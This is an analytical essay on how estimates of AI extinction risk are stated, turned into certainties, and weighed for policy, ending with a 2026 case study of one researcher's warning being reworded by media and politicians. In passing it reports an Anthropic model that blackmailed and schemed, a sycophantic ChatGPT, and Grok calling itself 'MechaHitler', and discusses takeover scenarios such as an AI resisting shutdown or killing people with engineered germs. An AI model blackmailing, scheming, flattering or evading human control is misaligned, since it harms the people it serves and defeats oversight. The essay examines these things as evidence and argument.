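They state most of their review's limits. They chose the three arguments they believed were most popular, and reconstructed them rather than closely following any one critic. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the review, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

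### The case for a high bar

The formula for the action threshold takes the credence p as given. In politics somebody has to supply it, and people who want a measure can usually come up with a p that is high enough. If a 2% chance of disaster is enough to trigger a ban, anyone who can produce a spreadsheet showing 2% can get a ban. The Finnish sceptic quotes a local saying that a skilled user of Excel can justify any decision. When the city council considers a new railway, supporters and opponents each bring a forecast that favours their side.

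Cotra's defence of a high bar is the most interesting one because she thinks applying one to AI could be disastrous. Courts exclude useful evidence, such as rumours about where the defendant was. Science does something similar through peer review, replication and preregistration (announcing a method before collecting the data). Both reach the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, but people who start far apart can end up agreeing. Suppose one person has a credence of 1% and another has 60%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves them to 3% and 82%, so they still disagree. A ratio of 10,000 takes them both to about 99% or higher. Scientific institutions are good at finding evidence with very large ratios, and they don't depend on each scientist being honest or unbiased.

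She fears that if governments loosened the link between policy and established science, they would more probably ban vaccines than regulate AI carefully. She therefore had more sympathy than most people worried about AI for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that estimates of AI existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy, though she strongly disagrees with them about the risk.

The trouble is that AI tools can change faster than careful studies can measure them. Cotra describes a randomised trial by the research group METR, which found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When her colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, for fear of having to do their usual tasks without AI. The earlier result was out of date before anyone could replace it.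 Cotra thinks that norms as conservative as these have "a serious chance of getting us killed". She still has some hope, though she doesn't say how much, that a consensus strong enough to support technical standards will form in time.

Her argument is a good reason to be strict about what counts as established, but it's less clearly a reason to be equally strict about every action. The Finnish sceptic calls existential risk from AI "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence", and as a rule about belief, that follows from Bayes' theorem. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to reach 95%, but a ratio of only about 10 to reach an action threshold of 1%. Whether 1% is the right threshold depends on the measure. It would be far too low for a vaccine ban, where a false alarm can kill people.

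The same sceptic replies that money spent on AI risk could go to causes with proven benefits, so the alternative to acting on weak evidence is often to act on good evidence somewhere else. That lost benefit belongs in the formula. It counts most against large spending and drastic restrictions, and much less against measures that mainly produce information. One commenter suggested requiring outside audits of companies that train the largest models, partly because the audits would help settle the argument. The sceptic is also happy for governments to prepare for hypothetical AI threats without waiting for proof, as part of general emergency planning, as Finland does for other crises. Such planning costs little and would matter enormously if a crisis came.

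## Arguments that assert certain doom or demand certain safety

People who warn about AI also replace probabilities with certainties. Some describe a possible disaster as certain, and others want developers to prove that a system is safe before anyone may build it.

The best-known recent warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The book is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them line by line, and training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read. They argue that a system trained to succeed at things will end up wanting things, and that its goals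 will only loosely match what its makers intended, much as evolution favoured reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would, on this view, have little use for humans and would win any fight with them.

### The condition and the confidence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like our present understanding. So the chance of everyone dying this way is the chance that somebody builds such a system multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if they do. Someone who puts the first at 40% and the second at 95% gives this outcome a 38% chance. If they quote the 95% without that condition, they more than double their own estimate.

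Critics sometimes leave out the condition. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes the two as believing that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. They do expect somebody to build superintelligence at some point, but they also want a treaty to stop anyone from building it with today's methods, and a treaty would be pointless if that were inevitable. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, calls their position "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

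Yudkowsky hasn't always kept the condition himself. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called survival "unattainable". He also told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Taken literally, that figure is the chance that superintelligence is built this way multiplied by the chance that it then kills him, so both must be at least 99.5%. That leaves at most a 0.5% chance that a treaty or anything else prevents it from being built.

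Harms thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the claim in its title, but doesn't argue that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who finishes one short book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made a mistake, because their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and failing to find them. He's right that the claim could be true even if they are overconfident. Still, "everyone dies" sounds certain, and readers who are asked to support a worldwide halt need to know how sure to be.

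Most of the field is much less sure. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger whose review of the book drew a long reply from Harms, puts it at 2.6%. He gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't. If those fail too, he gives a 60% chance that people catch a dangerous system and shut it down, and a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that everything goes wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

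Harms replies that anyone can make a disaster look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a middling probability, and that this list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI that does what they want. The result does depend heavily on the figures chosen. If the last four were 50%, 50%, 40% and 10%, the result would be 12%. But near-certainty also depends heavily on the figures, since a five-stage argument only reaches 95% if each stage has about a 99% chance of going wrong.

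Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some predictions are easy even when the details are hard. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their example that nobody knows which lottery numbers you will pick or which will come up, yet anyone can predict that you won't win. We can predict this because we know that winning tickets are a tiny share of the possible tickets and that every ticket is equally likely to win. For AI, someone would have to show that the safe outcomes are a tiny share of the *probable* ones, which is the point in dispute. Tyler Cowen made a similar mistake in the other direction when he treated extinction as one unlikely future among very many.

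Yudkowsky's record helps somewhat in judging how far to trust his confidence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes an early essay in which he guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, would arrive by 2010 at the latest, and called its deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty". The date was wrong, and the prediction about misuse can't be tested yet because the technology he had in mind still doesn't exist. One old essay isn't much evidence about his judgment today, but it is a reason not to take his certainty on trust.

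The case for drastic action doesn't need certainty. Scher and colleagues argue for an international halt on the basis of a 10% chance of extinction. By the formula for the action threshold, their position is consistent if failing to halt when the danger is real would be more than nine times as bad as halting unnecessarily. They admit that an unnecessary halt would do a lot of harm, since it would give up useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate is 2.6%, still calls the situation dire and wants the world to do far more about it. Someone who claims 99.5% can lose an argument they would have won by claiming 10%, because a sceptic only has to find one plausible way for things to go well.

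### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables and theory instead of evidence. (They have a stake in the answer because they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world.) In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, and "effectively zero empirical research". They want a theory that makes predictions about the systems we already have, and they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for an existing hostile superintelligence.

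Yudkowsky and Soares do list some evidence in an online supplement, including an Anthropic model that blackmailed and schemed, a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases fit their theory that training gives AI systems alien drives, and don't fit the theory that making AI nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are familiar human failings, and that AI systems rarely behave this way.

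Each side may be right about the comparison it chose. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in three theories: that AI drives are alien, that they are human-like, and that making AI nice is easy. Suppose also that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening under the first theory, 80% under the second and 10% under the third. The credences should then become 50%, 44% and 6%. With these invented figures, the incidents are strong evidence against the easy theory but barely help distinguish alien drives from human-like ones. That distinction may not matter much for safety. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

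Barnett and colleagues think everyday experience counts against the book, because millions of people use AI and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour little weight, since companies train their systems to sound friendly. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues say, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, replies that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so even one with bad goals would gain nothing by trying. If that's right, the lack of plots is weak evidence of safety, but good behaviour by today's systems can also hardly count against the theory, which is a large part of Barnett and colleagues' complaint.

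Another commenter made the best general defence of the book's method. Many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, the commenter said, because there are good reasons to think the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, and "structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". This seems right, since an engineer can reject a bridge design from calculations, before anyone builds it.

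A structural argument supports its conclusion only as far as its premises are credible. Suppose someone is 70% sure that the book's argument is sound, and would put the risk at 95% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate of the risk should then be about 70%, which is alarming but not close to certainty. They could reach 95% only by being completely sure that the argument is sound.

There are serious doubts about at least two of its premises, including the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can shape a brain only through the genes, whereas training adjusts every number in a neural network directly. Kraus adds that no engineer was around to pause evolution, test the results and make changes.

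The other doubtful premise is that there's a sharp line between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI that could. Yudkowsky and Soares think all the safety work has to be done before AI crosses that line and has to work on the first try afterward. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are as hard to shut down as Microsoft but no more able than Microsoft to conquer the world. During that period, people could find problems and fix them. Kraus can't find a clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to expect such a sharp line. He thinks they may be assuming a sudden jump in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans, which is possible but far from certain.

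### From "could" to "will"

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They borrow the phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for treating an if-then scenario as a forecast. Some of the papers, they report, assume that machines will become conscious. They also cite a paper in which Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. This case is different because Dung argues for the forecast instead of slipping into it from an if-then scenario.

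Bareis and colleagues object just as much to authors who give probabilities, because they think numbers make speculation seem precise and authoritative. Numbers can do that, but a probability is also the simplest way to say that something could happen without saying that it will. Bareis and colleagues are also sometimes unreliable about who believes what. They include Marc Andreessen among the people who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although his 2023 essay dismissed fears of extinction as unscientific.

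The shift from probability to certainty is easier to spot in short texts. Zvi Mowshowitz opens *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by saying that superintelligence poses large existential risks, then rephrases this as "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". He restores a "probably" in the next sentence. The actor Stephen Fry went further in a comment supporting the same statement, saying that superintelligence would "by definition" be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Superintelligence is usually defined only as AI that would outperform humans at cognitive tasks. A definition can't settle whether people could control it, which is the question in dispute.

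### When any chance is enough

A person can also avoid arguing about the probability by saying that it doesn't matter, as long as it isn't zero. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), Leben states that "any probability of infinite losses will always outweigh any possible finite gains." He takes this principle from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. Leben adds that the danger has to be plausible, and he thinks the destruction of humanity by AI is plausible and perhaps an infinite loss. By this principle, it seems that nobody should build AI.

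Leben then notes that humanity might also go extinct because it *didn't* build AI and so couldn't deal with some other threat, which would be an infinite loss too. He concludes that the two losses cancel out and that people should build AI for its ordinary benefits. But they cancel only because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, gives an infinite expected loss. If there were a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and a 0.1% chance that doing without it does, Leben would have to call the two dangers equal. If the loss were finite, the first danger would be a hundred times worse, so a principle that treats them as equal can't help anyone choose.

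The same problem arises without infinities. Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days for the loss of one, and hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more. Anyone who reasons like this can be exploited by someone who makes a large enough promise. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning, though philosophers still disagree about what it is.

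A 10% risk is very different from this. The table shows how large the loss must be, compared with the cost of a precaution that halves the risk, for the precaution to be worth taking.

| Credence that the harm will come | The loss must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20 times the cost |
| 1% | 200 times the cost |
| 1 in a million | 2 million times the cost |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 20 quadrillion times the cost |

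If the chance of extinction is 10%, the case for acting doesn't depend on an astronomical loss. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is 830 million, without counting future generations. At 3%, it is still about 250 million. At 1 in 10 quadrillion, it is less than a millionth of one death.

A chance that small matters only if someone counts the people who might live in the far future. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* does this by citing an estimate that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth if humanity survives. A 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving all of them is worth one expected life, and a higher estimate would make it worth more. The answer then depends entirely on the probability and the number of future people, and nobody can reliably estimate either. "The risk isn't zero" is an argument of this kind, because it's equally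 true of a 10% risk and of the chance that the mugger's magic is real. It can justify spending a little time on a question, but anyone who uses it to justify something expensive has to say roughly how large the risk is.

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same case for ordinary probabilities. People who work in AI safety told its author that the chance of human extinction within a decade was 10%, 20% or 50%, and none of them said one in a sextillion. The author's own guess is perhaps 1%, about the share of people who have red hair. But the essay then says we should freely develop only those technologies we "know for certain won't cause human extinction". This brings back the non-zero argument, since nobody knows anything about a new technology for certain.

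The accusation of Pascalian reasoning applies better to the chance that a particular action will help than to p(doom). *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that people should focus on this chance, though it also holds that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't that small. If the risk is 10% and someone's career would remove a billionth of it, their chance of making the difference is 1 in 10 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that still amounts to 0.8 expected lives saved, but a person could reasonably prefer to spend a forty-year career on something more certain to help. A government's safety rule might remove a tenth of the risk or more, so the government doesn't have the same reason to reject it.

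### Where developers do have to show safety

It is normal to make a company show that its product is safe. A drug company generally has to test a new medicine on people and satisfy a regulator before selling it. The company bears the burden of proof, and by default the drug stays off the market. But regulators weigh harms against benefits and don't require certainty or zero risk. They will accept side effects from a cancer drug that they wouldn't accept from a headache pill.

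The CryptoSlate op-ed *'People deserve to know this threat is coming'* mistakenly argues that because there is no permitted risk of death from vaccines or medicines, p(doom) must be "vanishingly small". The acceptable risk from vaccines is tiny because healthy people take them. The right comparison for AI depends on how much people would lose by going without it. Bostrom made this point in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in segyges's *against doom and pause ai*. He wrote that one could equally say that if *nobody* builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is going to die anyway. This is a strong consideration for someone who cares only about people alive today and thinks AI could greatly extend their lives, but a much weaker one for anyone who cares whether there are future generations.

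Drug trials work because a drug harms one patient at a time. If a drug killed 1 in 1,000 patients, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths among 3,000 patients, so a company that sees none can say with 95% confidence that the drug kills fewer than about 1 in 1,000. Rarer harms come to light after the drug goes on sale, when the regulator can still withdraw it. Aircraft makers can bend a wing until it snaps and shut down an engine in flight, and they also learn from crashes. In both industries, people can survive the failures, repeat the tests, and test something very close to what they will sell.

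Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence fails on all of these counts. Nobody can run a trial that might kill everyone. They also think safety tests on weaker systems won't carry over to superintelligence, and compare relying on them to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. If they're right, asking a developer for the kind of proof a drug company provides amounts to a ban. If Barnett and colleagues are right about the long middle period, developers could build up a safety record one generation at a time, and the same demand would be strict but possible to meet. So the people most confident in step-by-step testing have the least reason to object to that demand.

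### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the second is strong support from the public. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures.

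The sentence doesn't specify how safe is safe enough, and its signatories disagree. One of them, Mowshowitz, wants the risk to be very low but "not zero", and doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. Other signatories quoted in Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* come closer to asking for certainty. Yoshua Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, wants developers to *know* that the technology "cannot escape human control". But the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that the proposal isn't a ban "in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures.

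The first condition is reasonable if it is read moderately, as a threshold of credence. Suppose "safely" means that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. Lifting the ban at that threshold treats a catastrophe as 99 times as bad as needlessly keeping a safe system off the market. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would say that 99 is too low. On the strictest reading, the chance has to be zero, which no ratio of harms could justify.

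Requiring a consensus makes the test harder to pass than the 1% limit alone. If 60% of scientists put the risk at 0.1% and the other 40% put it at 2%, someone who trusted them all equally would put it at about 0.9%. That is under the limit, but the ban would presumably stay because 40% of the field would still put the risk above it. The Statement doesn't define a "broad" consensus, so it is unclear how large a minority could keep the ban in place.

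The demand for scientific consensus amounts to a veto unless scientists could someday reach that consensus for good reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions to the problem of controlling AI goals are right. Anyone who believes that should give a consensus no weight and want the ban to be permanent. (Soares signed the Statement, though he would have worded it differently.) Kraus thinks AI systems in the near future might be capable enough to help solve the problem and still safe enough to use. On his view, the demand is a standard of proof that somebody could eventually meet.

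The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the Statement's "until proven safe" clause because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had asked for superintelligence never to be built. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball's question about research is a good one, since a drug company is allowed to make a drug in order to test it, and the Statement doesn't specify an equivalent for superintelligence.

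The second condition gives the public a veto. People could refuse consent at a risk of one in a million or give it at 20%, so no evidence about safety would be enough to satisfy the condition. One can defend the veto on the democratic ground that people should have a say in risks that others impose on them. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions in advance. The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, while 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including anyone who was unsure.

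The harm from a false alarm depends on how governments would carry out the ban. Mowshowitz argues that if superintelligence isn't close, as the Statement's loudest critics believe, a reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. Scher and colleagues, who wrote their proposal partly to show what such a ban could look like, would go much further. They would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous system. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much to train its R1 model, which was already public when they wrote. Scher and colleagues would also keep the halt in place until the problem is solved, which could take decades.

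## How one warning changed as it spread in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Within a week, newspapers, other researchers, a Pentagon official and the president of the United States had responded. The posts are short and public, so anyone can check what later versions left out or added.

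### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

According to Coxon, AI's own developers sincerely think that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His claim includes a date but no probability, and it is about what the developers think, so it could be true even if they are wrong about AI.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human goals. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves.

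People soon treated the two posts as one warning, but Coxon's covered about four years and Hubinger's covered ten. If Hubinger's 10% risk is spread evenly over the decade, only about 4% falls before the end of 2030. That share should probably be smaller if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" about the figure, so the 10% is his own estimate and not Anthropic's. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, then widened the harm to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and wrote that it could happen "in the next few years".

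### The headlines

By the next morning the news site Axios had published VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, which quotes all three researchers. The headline has no number and no date. The first sentence sums up the posts as a warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", which fits Coxon's post but cuts Hubinger's ten years to about four. A few days later a blogger, paddo (2026), made the same change explicitly in *I Agree With Jacob*, writing that Anthropic's alignment lead had put extinction "at over 10% this decade". If the risk is spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, that figure is more than double his estimate for the years to 2030.

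CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* keeps the "more than" but omits the ten-year timeframe. It also combines "chance" with "could". Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and then, on the natural reading, gave the probability that it will. A 10% "chance AI could" do it might mean only a 10% chance that AI becomes able to, which is less alarming because AI might never use that ability.

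Maxwell's headline keeps the ten-year period but changes "more than 10%" to 10%. Her opening sentence says the figure applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's post. His estimate presumably already allows for the safeguards he expects people to build, whereas hers sounds like the risk if nobody builds any. Someone who read her version could reasonably relax on hearing that Anthropic was working on safeguards, but Hubinger knew about that work and still put the risk above 10%.

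These are small changes for a headline writer limited to about a dozen words, and both Axios and Maxwell quoted Hubinger exactly further down.

### From 10% to "non-zero"

Axios also published an explainer for people who had never heard of p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that the researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The time limit is right, but even a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion is "non-zero". "Acknowledged" also implies that the risk is a fact, when Hubinger was giving an opinion. A reader would come away more certain than Hubinger that there is a risk, without knowing how big he thinks it is.

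Scribner adds that there is "no scientific way to determine the odds". He's right that nobody can measure them the way they would measure a failure rate. The estimates he collects range from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who put the odds at 10% to 20% and told CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

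In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Quoted alone, either remark would misrepresent him as dismissive or confident. The two are consistent because a guess can be reasonable.

### The rebuttals

On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes his description of it: "We're going to unemploy 40% of Americans, we're going to destroy humanity". Michael was mocking a mood rather than quoting Coxon, but in his version the warning's "could" had become "going to" and the only remaining percentage was about jobs.

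Michael did make a claim of substance, which was that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. That could be a good answer on unemployment. It's harder to see how a market would punish a company for causing extinction. (He wasn't a neutral observer either. He had helped lead talks with Anthropic over military use of its AI, and when those failed the Pentagon declared the company a threat to the supply chain.)

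The same day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, a response to a television interview with Coxon. Hubinger could probably agree with the full headline, which ends "by 2030". If his figure is close to 10% over ten years, he thinks there is roughly a 96% chance that AI won't kill everyone by 2030.

Marcus's text is much more careful than his headline. He defends Coxon against false stories about his career and his politics, and considers him a credible witness to what people at the two companies think. But he rejects the step from superintelligence to "the complete annihilation of the human species", which he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication. He presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, but doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. These doubts are a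 reason to hold a lower credence than Hubinger's, whether or not anyone has claimed certainty. Marcus also tells readers they needn't worry about the scenario, however, and to support that he would have to say roughly how improbable he thinks it is.

A month later the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, reported Hubinger's figure correctly and then set it aside. The real counter-argument, he wrote, is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks the AI industry has taught the public to assume that the people who build AI know best how it will affect the world, and he is dismayed that so few journalists questioned this. The complaint is fair, and Marcus makes it too. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on war or on how societies survive disasters. But if insiders' fears are poor evidence, they should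 leave people's estimates of the risk about where they were. Discounting those fears doesn't justify the title's "not from AI", which puts the risk at zero.

Some critics go further and say that the companies spread fear to raise their share prices or to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers with no ties to the companies are about as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon himself left two months before his shares would have vested. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does less to answer Philip Ball, since sincere people can be wrong about matters outside their field.

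Even sincere agreement about the danger doesn't settle what to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and, according to paddo, published a plan to keep building. To paddo, this means their quarrel "was never about the facts". That conclusion may be hasty, but the two could still disagree about whether stopping would help.

### "Hoax"

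Reporters asked Donald Trump on September 10 whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, adding that he worried about losing the race with China. Four days later he posted that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The same day he told a technology conference by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

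The probability was now effectively zero, and the harm had expanded from extinction to "all other things bad". Two days earlier, Amodei had published a much more limited warning about swarms of AI agents doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage online. Read literally, "all other things bad" includes that damage too.

"Hoax" also accuses people of spreading something they know to be false. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested the panic was a coordinated "psyop". But insiders' beliefs are the one thing that Coxon and Hubinger were well placed to know about. Trump himself asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant to mock their business sense, but his question is a decent argument that they are serious.

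His point about China doesn't depend on the word "hoax". If slowing down would make the United States lose its lead, a false alarm would do more harm, so it would take a higher probability of disaster to justify slowing down. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could make this argument, but they would then have to say how much risk they would accept to keep the lead.

In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. By November his position had changed, at least in tone. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*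 (2026). Neither November remark includes a probability, so it's hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about the danger or about the politics.

### The versions side by side

| Date in 2026 | Who | Words used | Chance | Time limit | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 8 | Coxon | "could kill us all" | none given | end of the decade | the original claim, about insiders' beliefs |
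| Sept 8–9 | Hubinger | ">10% within the next decade" | over 10% | ten years | adds a number and a longer time limit |
| Sept 9 | VandeHei and Allen | "could destroy humans this decade" | none in the summary | this decade | merges the two time limits |
| Sept 9 | Maxwell | "without proper safeguards" | 10% | ten years | loses "more than", adds a condition |
| Sept 9 | CBS News, headline | "more than 10% chance" | over 10% | none | loses the time limit, doubles the hedge |
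| Sept 9 | Scribner | "non-zero chance" | anything above zero | next decade | loses the size of the risk |
| Sept 10 | Michael, in Claims Journal | "we're going to destroy humanity" | certainty | none | "could" becomes "going to" |
| Sept 10 | Marcus, headline | "not going to kill all humans" | flat denial | 2030 | uses Coxon's date and not Hubinger's |
| Sept 13 | paddo | "over 10% this decade" | over 10% | this decade | shortens Hubinger's time limit |
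| Sept 14 | Trump, in ABC News | "is a HOAX" | effectively zero | none | widens the harm, adds a charge of dishonesty |
| Oct 7 | Philip Ball, headline | "not from AI" | flat denial | none | drops the number that the article reports |
| November | Trump, in Reuters | "I don't mind guardrails" | none given | none | moves from the danger to the remedy |

The news reports got the number or the date wrong, but they all kept some form of "could" or "chance". The people arguing against the warning were the first to treat it as a claim of certainty.

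A single case can show that such changes happen and at which step, but not how often, especially as Coxon's warning was unusually famous. It also doesn't show what the changes caused. Trump had opposed AI regulation long before Coxon became known, and he might have said the same things if every headline had been accurate. Nor does anyone know which version most people absorbed. Coxon's thread, which contains no number, passed 150 million views within days, while Hubinger's post had about 37 million in the copy that Marcus reproduced.

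### Pinker and Alexander

Scholars writing at length also changed each other's claims. On September 20 Scott Alexander, who had criticised Tyler Cowen's agnosticism in 2023, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, arguing that formal debates "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy" and reward clever put-downs. The 2023 debate in Toronto somewhat supports him. Pinker suggested that bets be on "verifiable predictions" instead of an audience's vote. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips, but said he had meant the word for the scenarios, not for Alexander.

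In November Pinker published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the version Pinker quotes, an AI waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with engineered germs in mid-2030. Pinker adds that this is "not just a thought experiment", because Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

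Pinker reports the range fairly, linking a different post by Alexander for each end of it, and compares it with the odds of a politician winning a nomination, which makes the probability vivid without inflating it. The problem is that he puts it next to the scene with the germs, which is one detailed story among very many. Alexander's figure covers every way AI might kill everyone, so that scene must be far less probable. *AI 2027* also has another ending, in which people slow down and survive. A reader could easily finish Pinker's opening thinking that Alexander gives the germ story a one-in-three chance.

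The date causes more confusion. Pinker notes that Alexander hasn't given dates for extinction, but then writes that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the authors' "modal (most likely) year". They meant the year somebody would build human-level AI. In their own story, the killing happens three years later.

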